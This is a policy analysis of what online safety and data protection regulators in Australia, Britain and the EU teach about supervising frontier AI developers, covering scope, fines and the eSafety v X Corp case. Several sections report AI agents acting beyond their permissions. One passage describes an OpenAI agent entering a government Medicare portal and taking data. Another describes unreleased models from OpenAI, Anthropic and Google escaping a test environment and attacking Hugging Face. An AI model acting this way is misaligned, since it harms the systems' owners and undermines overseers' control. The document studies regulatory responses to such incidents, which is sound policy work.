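# What online safety and privacy regulators teach about overseeing frontier AI developers

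## Online safety and privacy regulators, and the AI companies they are compared with

An online safety regulator is a public body that enforces duties on online services, such as social networks and pornography sites, to limit illegal or harmful content and conduct. A data protection authority is a public body that enforces the law on how organisations collect and use personal data. Both are usually single-issue regulators, each responsible for one kind of harm. For years they have tried to make large technology companies answer questions, change their products and pay fines, with mixed results. Governments are now working out how to supervise frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The older regulators' record is relevant to that task partly because some companies, such as Google and Meta, both run huge online platforms and train large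 AI models.

### Online safety: eSafety and Ofcom

Australia's eSafety Commissioner (the name covers both the office and the person who runs it) was the first agency of its kind in the world, by eSafety's account. The government set it up in 2015 as the Office of the Children's eSafety Commissioner, to protect young people from serious cyberbullying on social media and to disrupt the spread of child sexual abuse material. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Excerpts From a Conversation with Julie Inman Grant, Australia's eSafety Commissioner*, the commissioner said that the office followed the suicide of a celebrity whom Twitter users had hounded, and that the minister responsible, Malcolm Turnbull, began with children because nobody could deny that they were vulnerable.

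Governments kept adding to the job. They asked Inman Grant to build a scheme against people who share intimate images of others without consent, and after the Christchurch terrorist attack the office gained powers over terrorist and extremely violent material. In June 2021 Parliament passed the Online Safety Act, which combined the earlier laws and added a scheme against severe abuse of adults. The Act took effect on 23 January 2022, according to *eSafety Commissioner*, from Australia's Department of Infrastructure. A 2024 amendment barred children under 16 from holding accounts on popular social media platforms, and eSafety has enforced that rule since December 2025.

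Much of eSafety's daily work starts with a complaint about one piece of content. Staff often begin by informally asking the platform to check the content against its own terms of service, because in their experience this gets content removed faster than a legal order does. If that fails, they can issue a removal notice, which normally gives the service 24 hours to comply. eSafety's *Compliance and Enforcement Policy* (2024) also sets out rules about platforms' wider conduct. Companies had no legal duty to meet the Basic Online Safety Expectations that the minister had published, but they were legally required to answer an information notice asking whether they had met them.

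Britain gave online safety to an existing regulator, Ofcom, through the Online Safety Act 2023. Ofcom already regulated broadcasting, telephones and the post, so it fits the single-issue label only loosely. It judges whether a service has assessed the risks to its users and taken appropriate steps against them. Unlike eSafety, it leaves platforms to decide which posts or accounts to take down.

Australia is moving towards that model. On 25 November 2026 its parliament passed the Digital Duty of Care Act, which requires online services to reduce the risk of harm before it occurs. McGuirk's *Australia passes online safety law, putting Big Tech at risk* (2026) reported that the Act's minimum safety standards will apply to games, apps and AI chatbots as well as social media. The September draft would also have replaced the existing industry codes and the non-binding Expectations, according to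 Mallesons' *Digital duty of care* (2026). The Act gives users their own right to sue platforms over harm, which So's *Parliament passes Digital Duty of Care legislation* (2026) attributed to a deal between the Labor government and the Greens. The opposition leader, Angus Taylor, has promised to repeal the law if his party wins the 2028 election.

The deal also changed the penalties. In June 2026 the government announced that it would double the maximum penalty for breaking the under-16 rule from A$49.5 million to A$99 million, according to AdNews' *Penalties doubled for breaches of social media age ban* (2026). A Senate committee backed higher penalties in August, according to So's *Senate committee backs bill boosting eSafety commissioner authority* (2026). The government first proposed a maximum of A$109 million for the new duty of care, and the Greens got it raised to 5% of a company's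 global revenue. Information Age's *Digital Duty of Care could cost Big Tech billions* (2026) gives the ceiling as A$109 million or up to 5%, so the fixed sum seems to remain as an alternative.

Other countries have followed Australia and Britain. Inman Grant described growth from "zero online safety regulators to about thirty" in under a decade. Most of them are therefore very young and have short records, including on questions that matter for AI.

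### Privacy: Ireland, Italy and Britain

Data protection authorities are older and more numerous, and those in the European Union share one law. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since May 2018, gives every national authority broadly the same powers to demand information, carry out audits, order a company to change or stop what it does with personal data, and fine it. Three authorities matter most here. Ireland's Data Protection Commission oversees many of the American platforms. Italy's Garante per la protezione dei dati personali (the Garante) acted early against an AI chatbot. Britain's Information Commissioner applies the domestic version of the GDPR that Britain kept after leaving the Union.

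Ireland's prominence comes from the GDPR's rule on cross-border cases. When a company handles the data of people in several EU countries, the authority in the country where the company has its main European base leads the case. The lead authority investigates, drafts a decision and sends it to the other authorities concerned, which have four weeks to object. If they object and the lead authority does not accept the objections, the European Data Protection Board, on which all the national authorities sit, settles the dispute with a binding decision. In urgent cases, another authority may act within its own territory for up to three months.

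Meta, TikTok, WhatsApp and Twitter have Irish companies on the Irish Data Protection Commission's published list of fines. A company with no base in the EU has no lead authority, so each national authority can act on its own. OpenAI was in that position in March 2023, when the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, ordered it to stop processing Italian users' data through ChatGPT.

### Who can impose a fine

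The five bodies' powers look similar on paper. They differ more in what has to happen before a company owes any money.

| Body | Legal basis | Main powers | Maximum penalty | Who imposes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| eSafety (Australia) | Online Safety Act 2021; Digital Duty of Care Act, passed November 2026 | Removal and blocking notices, information notices, enforceable undertakings | A$49.5m under the under-16 rule, before the increase announced in June 2026; up to 5% of global revenue under the new duty of care | A court, when eSafety sues |
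| Ofcom (Britain) | Online Safety Act 2023 | Information notices, orders to comply or repair harm, applications to court to disrupt a service | £18m or 10% of qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater | Ofcom |
| Data Protection Commission (Ireland) | GDPR; Irish Data Protection Act 2018 | Inquiries, orders to change or stop data processing | €20m or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | The commission, but a court must confirm the fine |
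| Garante (Italy) | GDPR; Italian data protection code | Inquiries, temporary or permanent bans on data processing | As in Ireland | The Garante |
| Information Commissioner (Britain) | UK GDPR; British Data Protection Act 2018 | Information, assessment and enforcement notices | £17.5m or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | The commissioner |

Ofcom, the Garante and the Information Commissioner can each fine a company without first winning a court case. At Ofcom, staff gather evidence, send the company a provisional decision, consider the reply and then decide. If a company disagrees with a fine from any of the three, it has to start the challenge itself.

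eSafety has to go to court for a civil penalty, a sum that a company must pay for breaking a rule without any criminal conviction. Short of that it can issue a formal warning, accept an undertaking (a company's binding promise to do or stop doing something) or send an infringement notice, which asks for payment without a trial. When a large company refuses to pay, eSafety must either drop the matter or sue. Justice Wheelahan of Australia's Federal Court gave judgment in 2026 in one such suit. eSafety had brought it against X Corp, the operator of the social network X, over a report that the company had submitted to the commissioner.

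Ireland's design falls between these two. The Data Protection Commission decides whether to fine a company and how much, but the company owes nothing until a court confirms the fine. If the company does not appeal, the commission must apply to the Circuit Court for confirmation. If it appeals, collection waits for the outcome. The commission's *Fines* lists totals of more than €4 billion imposed and roughly €20 million collected, and the need for court confirmation helps to explain the gap.

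Where penalties can run to billions, it seems reasonable to have a court test the investigator's evidence. But a court stage takes time, and the company usually has less reason than the regulator to hurry.

### Frontier AI developers and the events of autumn 2026

The Australian government uses "frontier" to mean the most advanced AI models that anyone can build at the time, according to ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026). A model can meet that definition one year and fail it the next because someone has trained a better one. In late 2026, frontier developers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but not the many businesses that build products on their models.

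One incident made the oversight of AI companies urgent in Australia. On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent, an AI system that carries out tasks with little human direction, got into a government portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and took information without permission. OpenAI told the government in September. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained to the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, that this was too slow, and OpenAI apologised for the breach and its response. In November it was still unclear whether the breach had broken any Australian law. By then Albanese had accepted an inquiry's recommendations, including possible changes to the criminal law, and announced a separate AI safety regulator.

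The vote on the Digital Duty of Care Act came two weeks later. Australia has therefore put AI chatbots under its online safety law while planning another body for frontier AI companies. The European Union already has such a body, the AI Office, which is the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models.

The Medicare case also shows a weakness in the comparison. eSafety learns a great deal from complaints, which Inman Grant described as the way her office spots new kinds of abuse as they happen and decides where to aim its broader powers. A bullied child or their parent knows that something is wrong and can report it. In the Medicare case, the victim was the Australian government, which heard of the breach from OpenAI three months late. A complaints scheme would have helped little, because someone has to notice a harm before they can complain about it. A supervisor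 of frontier AI will depend much more on what developers disclose and on whether it can check those disclosures.

### The order of the work, and how to judge it

A regulator that takes on a large company usually has much the same series of jobs to do, and Ofcom's case about Grok shows most of them. Grok, the chatbot of the AI company xAI, has an account on X. In early January 2026 there were reports that people were using it to make and share undressed images of real people and sexualised images of children. Ofcom (2026) contacted X on Monday 5 January and gave it until Friday to explain what it was doing to protect British users. X met the deadline. Ofcom opened a formal investigation on 12 January, and by 15 January X had announced measures to stop the Grok account from creating intimate images of people.

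Ofcom first needed scope, meaning a law that covered the service and the harm. X clearly had duties under the Online Safety Act. It was less certain whether xAI, which had built the system at fault, did too, and Ofcom was still assessing whether there was anything to investigate. Ofcom then had to ask its questions, with a four-day deadline, and check the answers. X's announcement of 15 January was its own account of what it had done. Ofcom welcomed the announcement but kept the investigation open.

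A regulator may also need urgent powers, because some harms must be addressed before a final decision. Ofcom can ask a court for business disruption measures, which are orders that cut a service off from payments, advertising or British users, and the court can grant them on an interim basis. If the investigation finds a breach, the regulator must decide how large a fine to impose, and it may be unable to collect it. X is an American company, so Ofcom has to enforce British law against a business based abroad. Ofcom says that any company serving people in Britain must obey British law, but it does not ask platforms to restrict what people elsewhere can see. The regulator also needs enough staff, money and independence to finish the process, whatever the company or the government of the day would prefer.

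Regulators tend to report their progress through these steps by counting what they have done. Ofcom announced in January 2026, less than a year after the first duties took effect, that it had opened investigations into more than 90 platforms and issued six fines, one of them for £1 million. The announcement also listed some results: pornography providers had introduced age checks, services that people had used to spread child abuse images had installed software that recognises known images, and some high-risk sites were no longer available from British internet addresses. These changes are a better test of a regulator than the number of investigations and fines, which measures effort, because a company can be under investigation for years without changing what it does.

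Counting enforcement cases can also make a good regulator look idle, because it leaves out problems solved informally. When an informal request from eSafety gets an abusive post taken down the same day, there may be no notice, fine or court file. Inman Grant said her office had a 90% success rate in removing the cyberbullying that children report. That is her own figure, and it covers individual pieces of content, so it does not measure whether the platforms became safer.

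It is hard to measure whether a regulator has changed what companies do. Platforms had removed more than 5 million accounts held by Australians under 16 by June 2026, but Albanese, whose government had introduced the age rule, said that month that there were still too many children on social media. A site that blocks British addresses keeps running for everyone else. Companies also change their products because of bad publicity or lawsuits in other countries, and it is often impossible to separate these causes from the regulator's influence. After an incident like the one in June, the test for a frontier AI developer would be whether it now tells the government within days, and whether it has changed how it runs its agents so that the next one stays out.

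## Deciding which companies, systems and harms a regulator covers

On 3 February, three weeks after opening its case against X, Ofcom explained in *Investigation into X, and scope of the Online Safety Act* (2026) why it could not bring a matching case against xAI, Grok's developer. The Online Safety Act applies only to particular kinds of service. It covered Grok's images when people shared them on X, but for the most part not when someone made them in the standalone Grok service.

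### Which chatbots Britain's law covers

Broadly, the Act covers services where people can share content with one another (user-to-user services), search services, and services that publish pornography. A chatbot falls outside the Act if people can interact only with the chatbot, it does not search multiple websites or databases for its answers, and it cannot generate pornographic content.

X is a user-to-user service. The Grok account on X replied in posts that other people could see, so X had to assess the risk of illegal images spreading and quickly remove any it found.

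Standalone Grok is a harder case because the Act can cover one feature of a chatbot without covering the rest. A chatbot that searches the web counts as a search service, but an image it makes without searching is generally outside the Act unless the image is pornographic or users can share it with each other on the service. Ofcom therefore could not investigate whether standalone Grok was creating illegal images. It was still considering a case against xAI over age checks, which the Act requires of services that publish pornography. Age checks keep children from seeing pornography, but they would not protect a woman whose photograph an adult user had altered.

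The criminal law changed faster, making it illegal from 6 February to create an intimate image of someone without their consent or to ask for one. A person who asked standalone Grok for such an image could then be committing a crime, but the Online Safety Act did not require the company running the tool to stop it from producing the image.

Defining scope this way suits social networks, where the harm comes from content passing between people. It suits AI models poorly, because a developer takes on new legal duties by adding web search to its chatbot but not by making its model far more capable.

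### Parliament's slow repair

The government responded within weeks. In February it planned to amend the Crime and Policing Bill to require chatbots outside the Act to protect their users from illegal content, according to Lewis Silkin's *Online safety reforms to be fast tracked amid rising AI risks* (2026). On 18 March the House of Lords voted for a harsher measure, which would make it a criminal offence to develop or supply a chatbot that produces certain content, according to RPC's *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots*. The government preferred to extend the regulatory scheme.

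The bill became law on 29 April. According to Osborne Clarke's *Online Safety*, it created offences that both companies and individuals can commit, aimed at tools that generate intimate images or child sexual abuse material. It also let ministers widen the Online Safety Act later, through regulations, to cover chatbots in general.

They have not used it yet. On 8 December 2026 the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS) opened a consultation on how to use it, described in *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026). The consultation covers image, video and audio generators, and tools that act on a user's behalf. It runs until 26 January 2027, and regulations are due before Parliament later that year. Ten months after Ofcom described the gap, Parliament had outlawed the worst image generators, but the provider of a standalone chatbot still had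 no general duty to assess whether the chatbot might produce illegal content.

Lorna Woods, a law professor at Essex University who advises the Online Safety Act Network, objected to this method in Tech Policy Press's *UK seeks more powers under Online Safety Act to tackle AI harms*. She said ministers could in effect expand the Act by a third, with Parliament getting only a yes-or-no vote on the new rules. That is a real drawback, and the method, though meant as a shortcut, has not been very quick so far. The planned duties also concern illegal content, so an AI agent that breaks into a company's network would probably remain a matter for other laws, even if Ofcom regulated the chatbot built on the same model.

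### Australia's catch-all category

Australia had less need for a new statute because its Online Safety Act has a catch-all category, "designated internet services". The category covers almost any website or app that gives people access to material online and is not in another category, such as social media. It can include a chatbot that talks to one person at a time.

The government and eSafety used that breadth to cover AI services. In May 2024 the minister added generative AI to the Basic Online Safety Expectations. An industry standard that took effect in December 2024 covers AI services at high risk of producing child abuse material, including some "nudify" services, which turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes. In September 2025 eSafety registered industry codes that require AI companions (chatbots that act as a friend or lover) to keep children away from sexual content and material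 that encourages self-harm. eSafety had already sent information notices to several companion companies by the time the codes took effect in March 2026.

Australia therefore had binding rules for one-to-one chatbots in force before Britain had taken the power to write them. But a catch-all lets the regulator largely decide whom to regulate, and Woods objects to something similar in Britain. Although the Australian codes cover a much wider range of services, they still regulate material that people see or make, so they add little to the range of harms covered.

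### Personal data as a way in

Britain's privacy regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, could act against xAI over standalone Grok even though Ofcom could not. On the day of Ofcom's statement, it announced an investigation into X and xAI, covering the development of Grok as well as its use. It planned to examine whether the companies had handled personal data lawfully and had built in safeguards against using people's data to make harmful images. A photograph of a recognisable person is personal data whether or not anyone shares the altered version, so the office's power to act did not depend on the type of service.

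The GDPR also applies to model training. Developers train large language models on huge amounts of text, much of it from the web, and that text includes names, opinions and details of people's lives. Collecting this text and training on it both count as processing personal data, so the company needs a legal basis. Italy's Garante relied on the GDPR to act against ChatGPT in 2023, before the EU had rules written for AI models.

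National authorities then needed a common view of how the GDPR applies to a model, so Ireland's Data Protection Commission asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) for an opinion. The Board adopted Opinion 28/2024 on 17 December 2024. The opinion covers when a model counts as anonymous, whether a company can rely on "legitimate interest" to develop or deploy one, and what happens to a model if its developer trained it unlawfully.

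Anonymity matters because the GDPR does not apply to anonymous data. The EDPB rejected the idea that a trained model is always anonymous just because it stores numbers instead of text. According to Mondaq's *EDPB publishes opinion on personal data processing relating to AI model development*, a model is anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone could extract personal data from it directly or obtain such data by asking it questions. Authorities judge this case by case, considering all the means someone might reasonably use, and a developer that claims anonymity has to produce evidence.

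Legitimate interest is a legal basis for using personal data without consent. The company must have a lawful purpose, need the data to achieve it, and show that people's rights do not outweigh its interest. The Board accepted that legitimate interest could justify both training and running a model. Jameson, Kowalczuk-Pakula and colleagues wrote in *EDPB weighs in on key questions on personal data in AI models* that companies welcomed the confirmation but had hoped for more practical help.

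Meta soon relied on legitimate interest to train its models on public posts by adult users in the EU. In May 2025, shortly before the training began, a German consumer group asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne to stop it. The court refused after a summary examination under data protection law, accepting that Meta could rely on that basis, and the training went ahead.

An authority's decision in such a case concerns personal data, but a model can learn dangerous skills without any. It can learn to break into computers from public code and practice exercises that contain no personal data. Biology papers include their authors' names, but a model would still learn the virology if a developer removed every name. Under the anonymity test, if a developer could prove that its model had memorised nothing about any living person, the GDPR would no longer apply to the model's later use, however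 dangerous the model was.

The GDPR only partly covers models that a company keeps for its own staff. It applies to the processing of personal data whether or not the company releases a product, so it can cover the training of such a model. But if the company has no base in the EU, the law applies mainly when it offers goods or services to people there or monitors their behaviour, and a company seems to do neither by using a model only internally.

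### Whether the EU AI Act covers a model in testing

The EU wrote a law for AI models, the AI Act, but its scope is also disputed. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development that take place before a company places a model on the market or puts it into service. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that unreleased models had escaped a closed test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic then disclosed a similar incident, as did Google in September (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*).

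Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer at the firm William Fry, thinks the Act clearly does not cover such cases. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), he told Euronews that the Act's drafters had never imagined agents escaping during tests, and that calling an escape "putting into service" was a stretch. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the underlying difficulty is that the Act is "product legislation", organised around the moment when a product reaches the market. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was supplying Hugging Face or anyone else with a product when its model escaped.

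The main reply based on the Act's text is that the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, as MLex (2026) noted. A company cannot try out a system on the public and call it research. It is less clear that this limit applies to an accident, since nobody at OpenAI had chosen Hugging Face as a test site. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, relied instead on the purpose of the law. He argued to MLex that nobody can read the Act as leaving a "regulatory black hole" around an experimental agent that has started operating in the real world.

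The European Commission, whose AI Office enforces these rules, believes that it can act, but it has explained why in different ways:

- It told MLex that a company's internal use of a model might count as placing it on the market, and that it would assess each incident separately.
- It told Soares that the duties on providers of advanced models run from the start of the main training run until the company retires the model.
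- An unnamed official told Euronews that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but that the Act applies once a model escapes and affects the EU market, as Bot Mutiny reported. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the incident affected customers in the EU.

These positions are hard to reconcile. If the duties begin with training, the Commission has no obvious reason to hold off during testing. The official's version has the narrowest reach and a strange result. The Act's main safety duties are to assess and reduce risks in advance, but a developer would learn only after failing to meet those duties that they had applied. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who worked on the Act, told MLex that assessing each case separately was "not enough for legal certainty". He said the Act needs updating if the exemption really is that broad.

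Covering internal use would let a supervisor step in earlier, because companies often use a model internally well before they sell it. OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before release, as Pistillo (2025) noted in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, and Anthropic used versions of Claude Opus 4.7 substantially in-house before deploying it. Some models may never be released. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, pointed to OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face break-in, which attributed the broadest confirmed role to a research model that existed only inside the company.

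Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025) set out a detailed case that the Act covers internal deployment. The Act applies to AI systems that a provider puts into service, which Apollo argued includes systems that a developer makes available for its own use in the EU. The case is harder to make for general-purpose models, because the Act refers to placing them on the market but not to putting them into service. Apollo relied on Recital 97, one of the explanatory notes at the front of the Act, under which a model can count as placed on the market once its developer builds it into a system. A model used inside a frontier company normally has tools and permissions around it, so it is usually part of a system.

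Recital 97 also complicates this view because it excludes models used for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A company could argue that much of its research meets these conditions.

Article 2(6) of the Act separately exempts models that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research. Apollo Research read this exemption narrowly, so a model that helps build the next commercial product would not qualify. Even on that reading, training and experiments before any deployment stay outside the Act. Whether the Act covers a model under evaluation therefore depends largely on whether the company was already using it for work or still only studying it, and outsiders would struggle to tell which.

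The exemption may protect academics less than they expect. Researchers who post code and models on GitHub or Hugging Face alongside a conference paper could come under the Act, according to *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025). A university group that publishes a modest model might then have duties under the Act, while a large company can dispute whether those duties apply to a powerful model it has not released.

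Scope also limits what the AI Office can do once it has a case. It can ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model from the EU market, but this is little use if the model was never on that market. Harshvardhan Pandit, of the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a company could also say it had shut down the model at fault and moved to another. He suggested that regulators specify other measures they might require, such as cutting off a model's internet access until the company fixes the safety problem.

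A formal case may settle the question. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the AI Office could open proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic that month, although the decision might be delayed until January (Faisal 2026, *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic*). California avoided much of this argument because its 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, explicitly requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models.

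### Ways of drawing the line

| What brings a company or model in | Where lawmakers have used it | What can slip through |
|---|---|---|
| Type of service | Britain's Online Safety Act | A one-to-one chatbot without web search or pornography |
| Use of personal data | GDPR | Hacking skill learned from code and exercises |
| Release on a market | EU AI Act | A model that stays inside the company, if the narrow reading prevails |
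| Training compute | EU AI Act, SB 53 | A capable model that was cheap to train |
| Capability | EU AI Act, by Commission decision | An ability that nobody has tested for |
| Revenue | SB 53 | A well-funded developer with no sales |

Training compute is the number of calculations that a developer uses to train a model. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 calculations (ten trillion trillion) poses "systemic risk", and adds safety and security duties. Secure Privacy, a company that sells compliance software, estimated that roughly 5 to 15 providers worldwide are above that line. Compute is attractive as a threshold because a developer can estimate it before training starts, and so can a regulator that knows how many chips the developer will use and for how long.

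The weakness is that developers keep learning to do more with less. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, reported that its V3 model of December 2024 used 37 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) at a time and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. A standard rule of thumb allows six operations per parameter per token:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24

That is about a third of the European threshold, yet the model came close to the best American models of the time on many tests. Lowering the threshold would cover more such models, along with many harmless ones.

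Capability is closer to what a supervisor cares about. The European Commission can designate a model as a systemic risk even if it falls below the compute threshold, and has said that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive. But someone has to measure capability first. The developer usually runs the tests, and it has a reason not to test thoroughly if a high score brings new duties. Measurement can also come too late. OpenAI was evaluating its models' hacking skills when they escaped and attacked Hugging Face.

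A revenue threshold is easy to check from a company's accounts and spares small firms a burden meant for large ones, but revenue is a weak sign of danger. In 2024 Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, co-founded Safe Superintelligence, which said it would release no product before superintelligence. Investors soon put a billion dollars into it. A company like that can afford to train a large model while reporting almost no sales.

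Lawmakers can combine these tests, and a law covers fewer companies if it requires all of them than if it requires any one. SB 53 puts its heavier duties, including the one on internal use, on developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and also have annual revenue above $500 million, so a company that falls short on either count avoids those duties. Under the AI Act, a model can qualify through its compute or through a Commission decision about its capabilities. A dangerous model trained with little compute can therefore still be covered, but only if the AI Office finds out about it.

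## Making companies answer questions

Regulators learn most of what they know about a company by asking it. Their main tool is the information notice, a legally binding demand for answers or documents. The best-documented fight over one began on 22 February 2023, when Australia's eSafety sent a notice to Twitter. eSafety had its answers a little over ten weeks later, but took three more years to get a court to confirm that some of them were late.

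### eSafety v X Corp

The notice contained 31 questions about how far Twitter had met the Basic Online Safety Expectations on child sexual abuse material over about a year. According to the Federal Court of Australia's *eSafety Commissioner v X Corp (Civil Penalty)* (2026), a typical question began with a part that Twitter could answer with yes, no or a number, followed by parts that needed an explanation. Twitter had 35 days to respond, until 29 March.

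On 15 March Twitter, Inc. merged into X Corp and ceased to exist as a separate company. X Corp sent eSafety a report on the due date. It left blank five parts of the questionnaire that it could have answered, and answered another 25 less fully than it could have. According to Information Age, the gaps included how quickly Twitter responded to users' reports of abuse material and what it did to detect livestreamed abuse. On 6 April eSafety sent X Corp a list of what was missing, and X Corp responded on 5 May.

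eSafety published its findings from this round of notices in October 2023. Google had also fallen short, and eSafety gave it a formal warning. X got an infringement notice for A$610,500. eSafety alleged that X had been in breach on each day from the deadline until 5 May, according to CADE Project's *Australian Federal Court upholds online safety enforcement against X Corp*. The total works out at A$16,500 a day for 37 days.

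X did not pay. It asked the Federal Court to declare that it had never been required to answer, because eSafety had addressed the notice to Twitter, Inc., which no longer existed when the answers were due.

| Date | Event | Time since the notice |
|---|---|---|
| 22 February 2023 | eSafety sends the notice to Twitter | – |
| 15 March 2023 | Twitter merges into X Corp | 3 weeks |
| 29 March 2023 | X submits an incomplete report | 5 weeks |
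| 5 May 2023 | X responds on the gaps | 10 weeks |
| 3 October 2023 | eSafety issues the infringement notice | 7 months |
| December 2023 | eSafety sues for a civil penalty | 10 months |
| 4 October 2024 | The Federal Court rules that X had to answer | 19 months |
| 31 July 2025 | The Full Court dismisses X's appeal | 29 months |
| 21 May 2026 | The Federal Court orders the agreed penalty | 39 months |

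The dispute over the merger took up 22 of those months, from the infringement notice to the appeal ruling. Australian courts use foreign law to decide what has become of a foreign company, so Wheelahan applied the law of Nevada, where X Corp was incorporated. The judge found that under Nevada law X Corp had taken on all of Twitter's liabilities, "including the regulatory obligations", according to AAP's *X Corp loses court challenge over child abuse notice*. On appeal, X's barrister, Bret Walker, argued that the judge should have found that Twitter "ceased to exist" at the merger, according to The Nightly's *Elon Musk's X Corp loses Australian legal fight against eSafety Commissioner*. The Full Court rejected every ground of the appeal.

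The court had paused eSafety's penalty case while X's challenge ran. In May 2026 the two sides gave Justice Wheelahan an agreed statement of facts and jointly proposed that X pay a penalty of A$650,000, against a maximum of A$687,500, plus A$100,000 towards eSafety's costs. He approved the penalty and said that an amount near the maximum would be a real deterrent to a company of X's size.

That is hard to accept given the size of the penalty. X's revenue in 2024 was about A$3.63 billion, so the penalty was roughly an hour and a half of revenue. It was only A$39,500 more than the infringement notice X had refused to pay in 2023. Including the contribution to costs, X's years of resistance cost it an extra A$139,500, plus whatever it paid its own lawyers. A company that wants time could reasonably consider that a low price. eSafety's main gain from the litigation was the ruling on mergers.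 As Inman Grant said in eSafety's *Full Federal Court rejects X Corp. appeal*, the ruling confirmed that one foreign company cannot shed its Australian obligations by merging with another.

### What a company is "capable" of answering

The Act requires a company to comply with a notice only "to the extent that the person is capable of doing so". Some such limit is fair, since a company cannot report a figure that nobody recorded. But if a company leaves an answer blank, the regulator must show that it could have answered in order to prove a breach, and the company holds nearly all the evidence for that.

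Suppose a regulator sends a company a notice asking for the average time its moderators take to deal with a report of child abuse. The company replies that it does not keep that figure. The regulator answers that the times are in a database and an engineer could calculate the average in an afternoon. The company then says the times are spread over several systems and the engineer who understood them has left. Both sides may be telling the truth. The outcome depends on whether "capable" covers figures the company would have to calculate, how many people it must assign to the work, and whether it can plead incapacity after deleting the data, none of which the wording settles.

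Justice Wheelahan wrote that X's compliance "might have been the subject of extensive argument" because of that phrase, and he counted the time saved as a reason to approve the settlement. X admitted that it could have answered more. In return, the joint submissions to the court included points in X's favour: the breach had been short, the notice was the first of its kind that Twitter had received, and answering had taken a lot of time, partly because of how X stored its data. The judge accepted that these points reduced the need to deter X in particular. Oddly for a reporting law, a company can therefore end up paying slightly less because its records are badly organised.

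The Federal Court of Australia's *eSafety Commissioner v X Corp* (2024), which concerned a dispute over removing a video worldwide, records that Parliament used the same phrase for removal notices. X also objected to the form of a later notice, which eSafety sent in March 2024 about terrorist and violent extremist material. This time it went to a tribunal and disputed whether the commissioner's power to specify the "manner and form" of a report lets her ask questions at all. According to eSafety, the tribunal decided that she may ask questions but must frame them by reference to the Basic Online Safety Expectations.

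### The AI companion notices

eSafety had an easier time with four makers of AI companions. On 16 October 2025 it sent notices to the companies behind Character.AI, Chai, Nomi and Chub AI, asking about the three months to the end of September. It wanted to know how they checked users' ages, how they enforced their own terms of service, and how many people they employed on safety. It also asked about the models themselves: the training data, the fine-tuning (further training for a particular use), whether the company regularly tested the models for safety failures, and what it did about dangerous prompts and outputs.

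eSafety's *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps* followed in March 2026, about five months after the notices. None of the four had robust age checks. They relied on app store ratings or on users stating their own age, although eSafety estimated from a survey that about 200,000 Australian children had used an AI companion. Nomi and Chub AI had no staff dedicated to safety or moderation. Only Character.AI directed users to help when it detected self-harm in their prompts.

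| Service | A gap that eSafety found | What the company changed or promised |
|---|---|---|
| Character.AI | Did not ban or suspend users when it detected prompts about new child abuse material | Introduced age checks for Australians in early 2026 and removed open-ended chat for under-18s |
| Chai | Did not check outputs across all its models | Ended free access to companion chat, redirected some harmful prompts and upgraded its reporting tools |
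| Nomi | Suspended users for only seven days if they repeatedly sought child abuse material | Committed to more age checks and to better detection of child abuse and self-harm material |
| Chub AI | Did not detect prompts about self-harm | Blocked users in Australia |

eSafety called these moves positive developments, and they probably did reduce the number of Australian children talking to sexual chatbots. They differ a lot in quality, though. A subscription fee keeps out children without a bank card but does not establish anyone's age, and Nomi's age checks were still a promise. Chub AI stayed open to children everywhere else.

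The notices' effect is also uncertain. In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had ordered seven chatbot companies, including Character.AI's developer, to explain how they limited harm to children, and American families were suing the developer. Australia's industry codes for companion chatbots were also about to take effect, with penalties of up to A$49.5 million for a company that defied a direction to comply. Chub AI's withdrawal is the clearest effect of Australian regulation, because the company withdrew only from Australia.

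Some of the numbers companies gave were hard to interpret. Character.AI counted 1,527 confirmed reports of child abuse material worldwide in the quarter, while Chai counted eight and Nomi two. Character.AI was the most popular of these services among Australian children, so it would probably get more reports. But a company can also get a low count by making reports difficult to file or by having nobody read them. A regulator that asks for a count should ask in the same notice how the company produced it.

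eSafety published its findings on the companion apps five months after sending the notices, not much faster than the roughly eight months it took in the 2023 round, which included X. The companies differed more in what they did afterwards. eSafety's February 2026 list of legal proceedings shows no challenge by any of the four companion companies. They were small, and two of them employed no moderators, so they were unlikely to fund three years of argument about Nevada company law, as X did. Frontier AI developers have far more money, so a supervisor should expect them to behave more like X if a question threatens something they value.

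### The challenge to Ofcom's data demands

Britain gave Ofcom a broader power. Under section 100 of the Online Safety Act, Ofcom can demand any information it needs to exercise its online safety functions, or to decide whether to exercise them. In February 2026 it used this power to demand six kinds of data from Meta, TikTok and X, including user numbers and how often British users appealed against moderation decisions. The demand also covered how many posts the companies had removed or restricted, and how many users had been exposed to harmful content.

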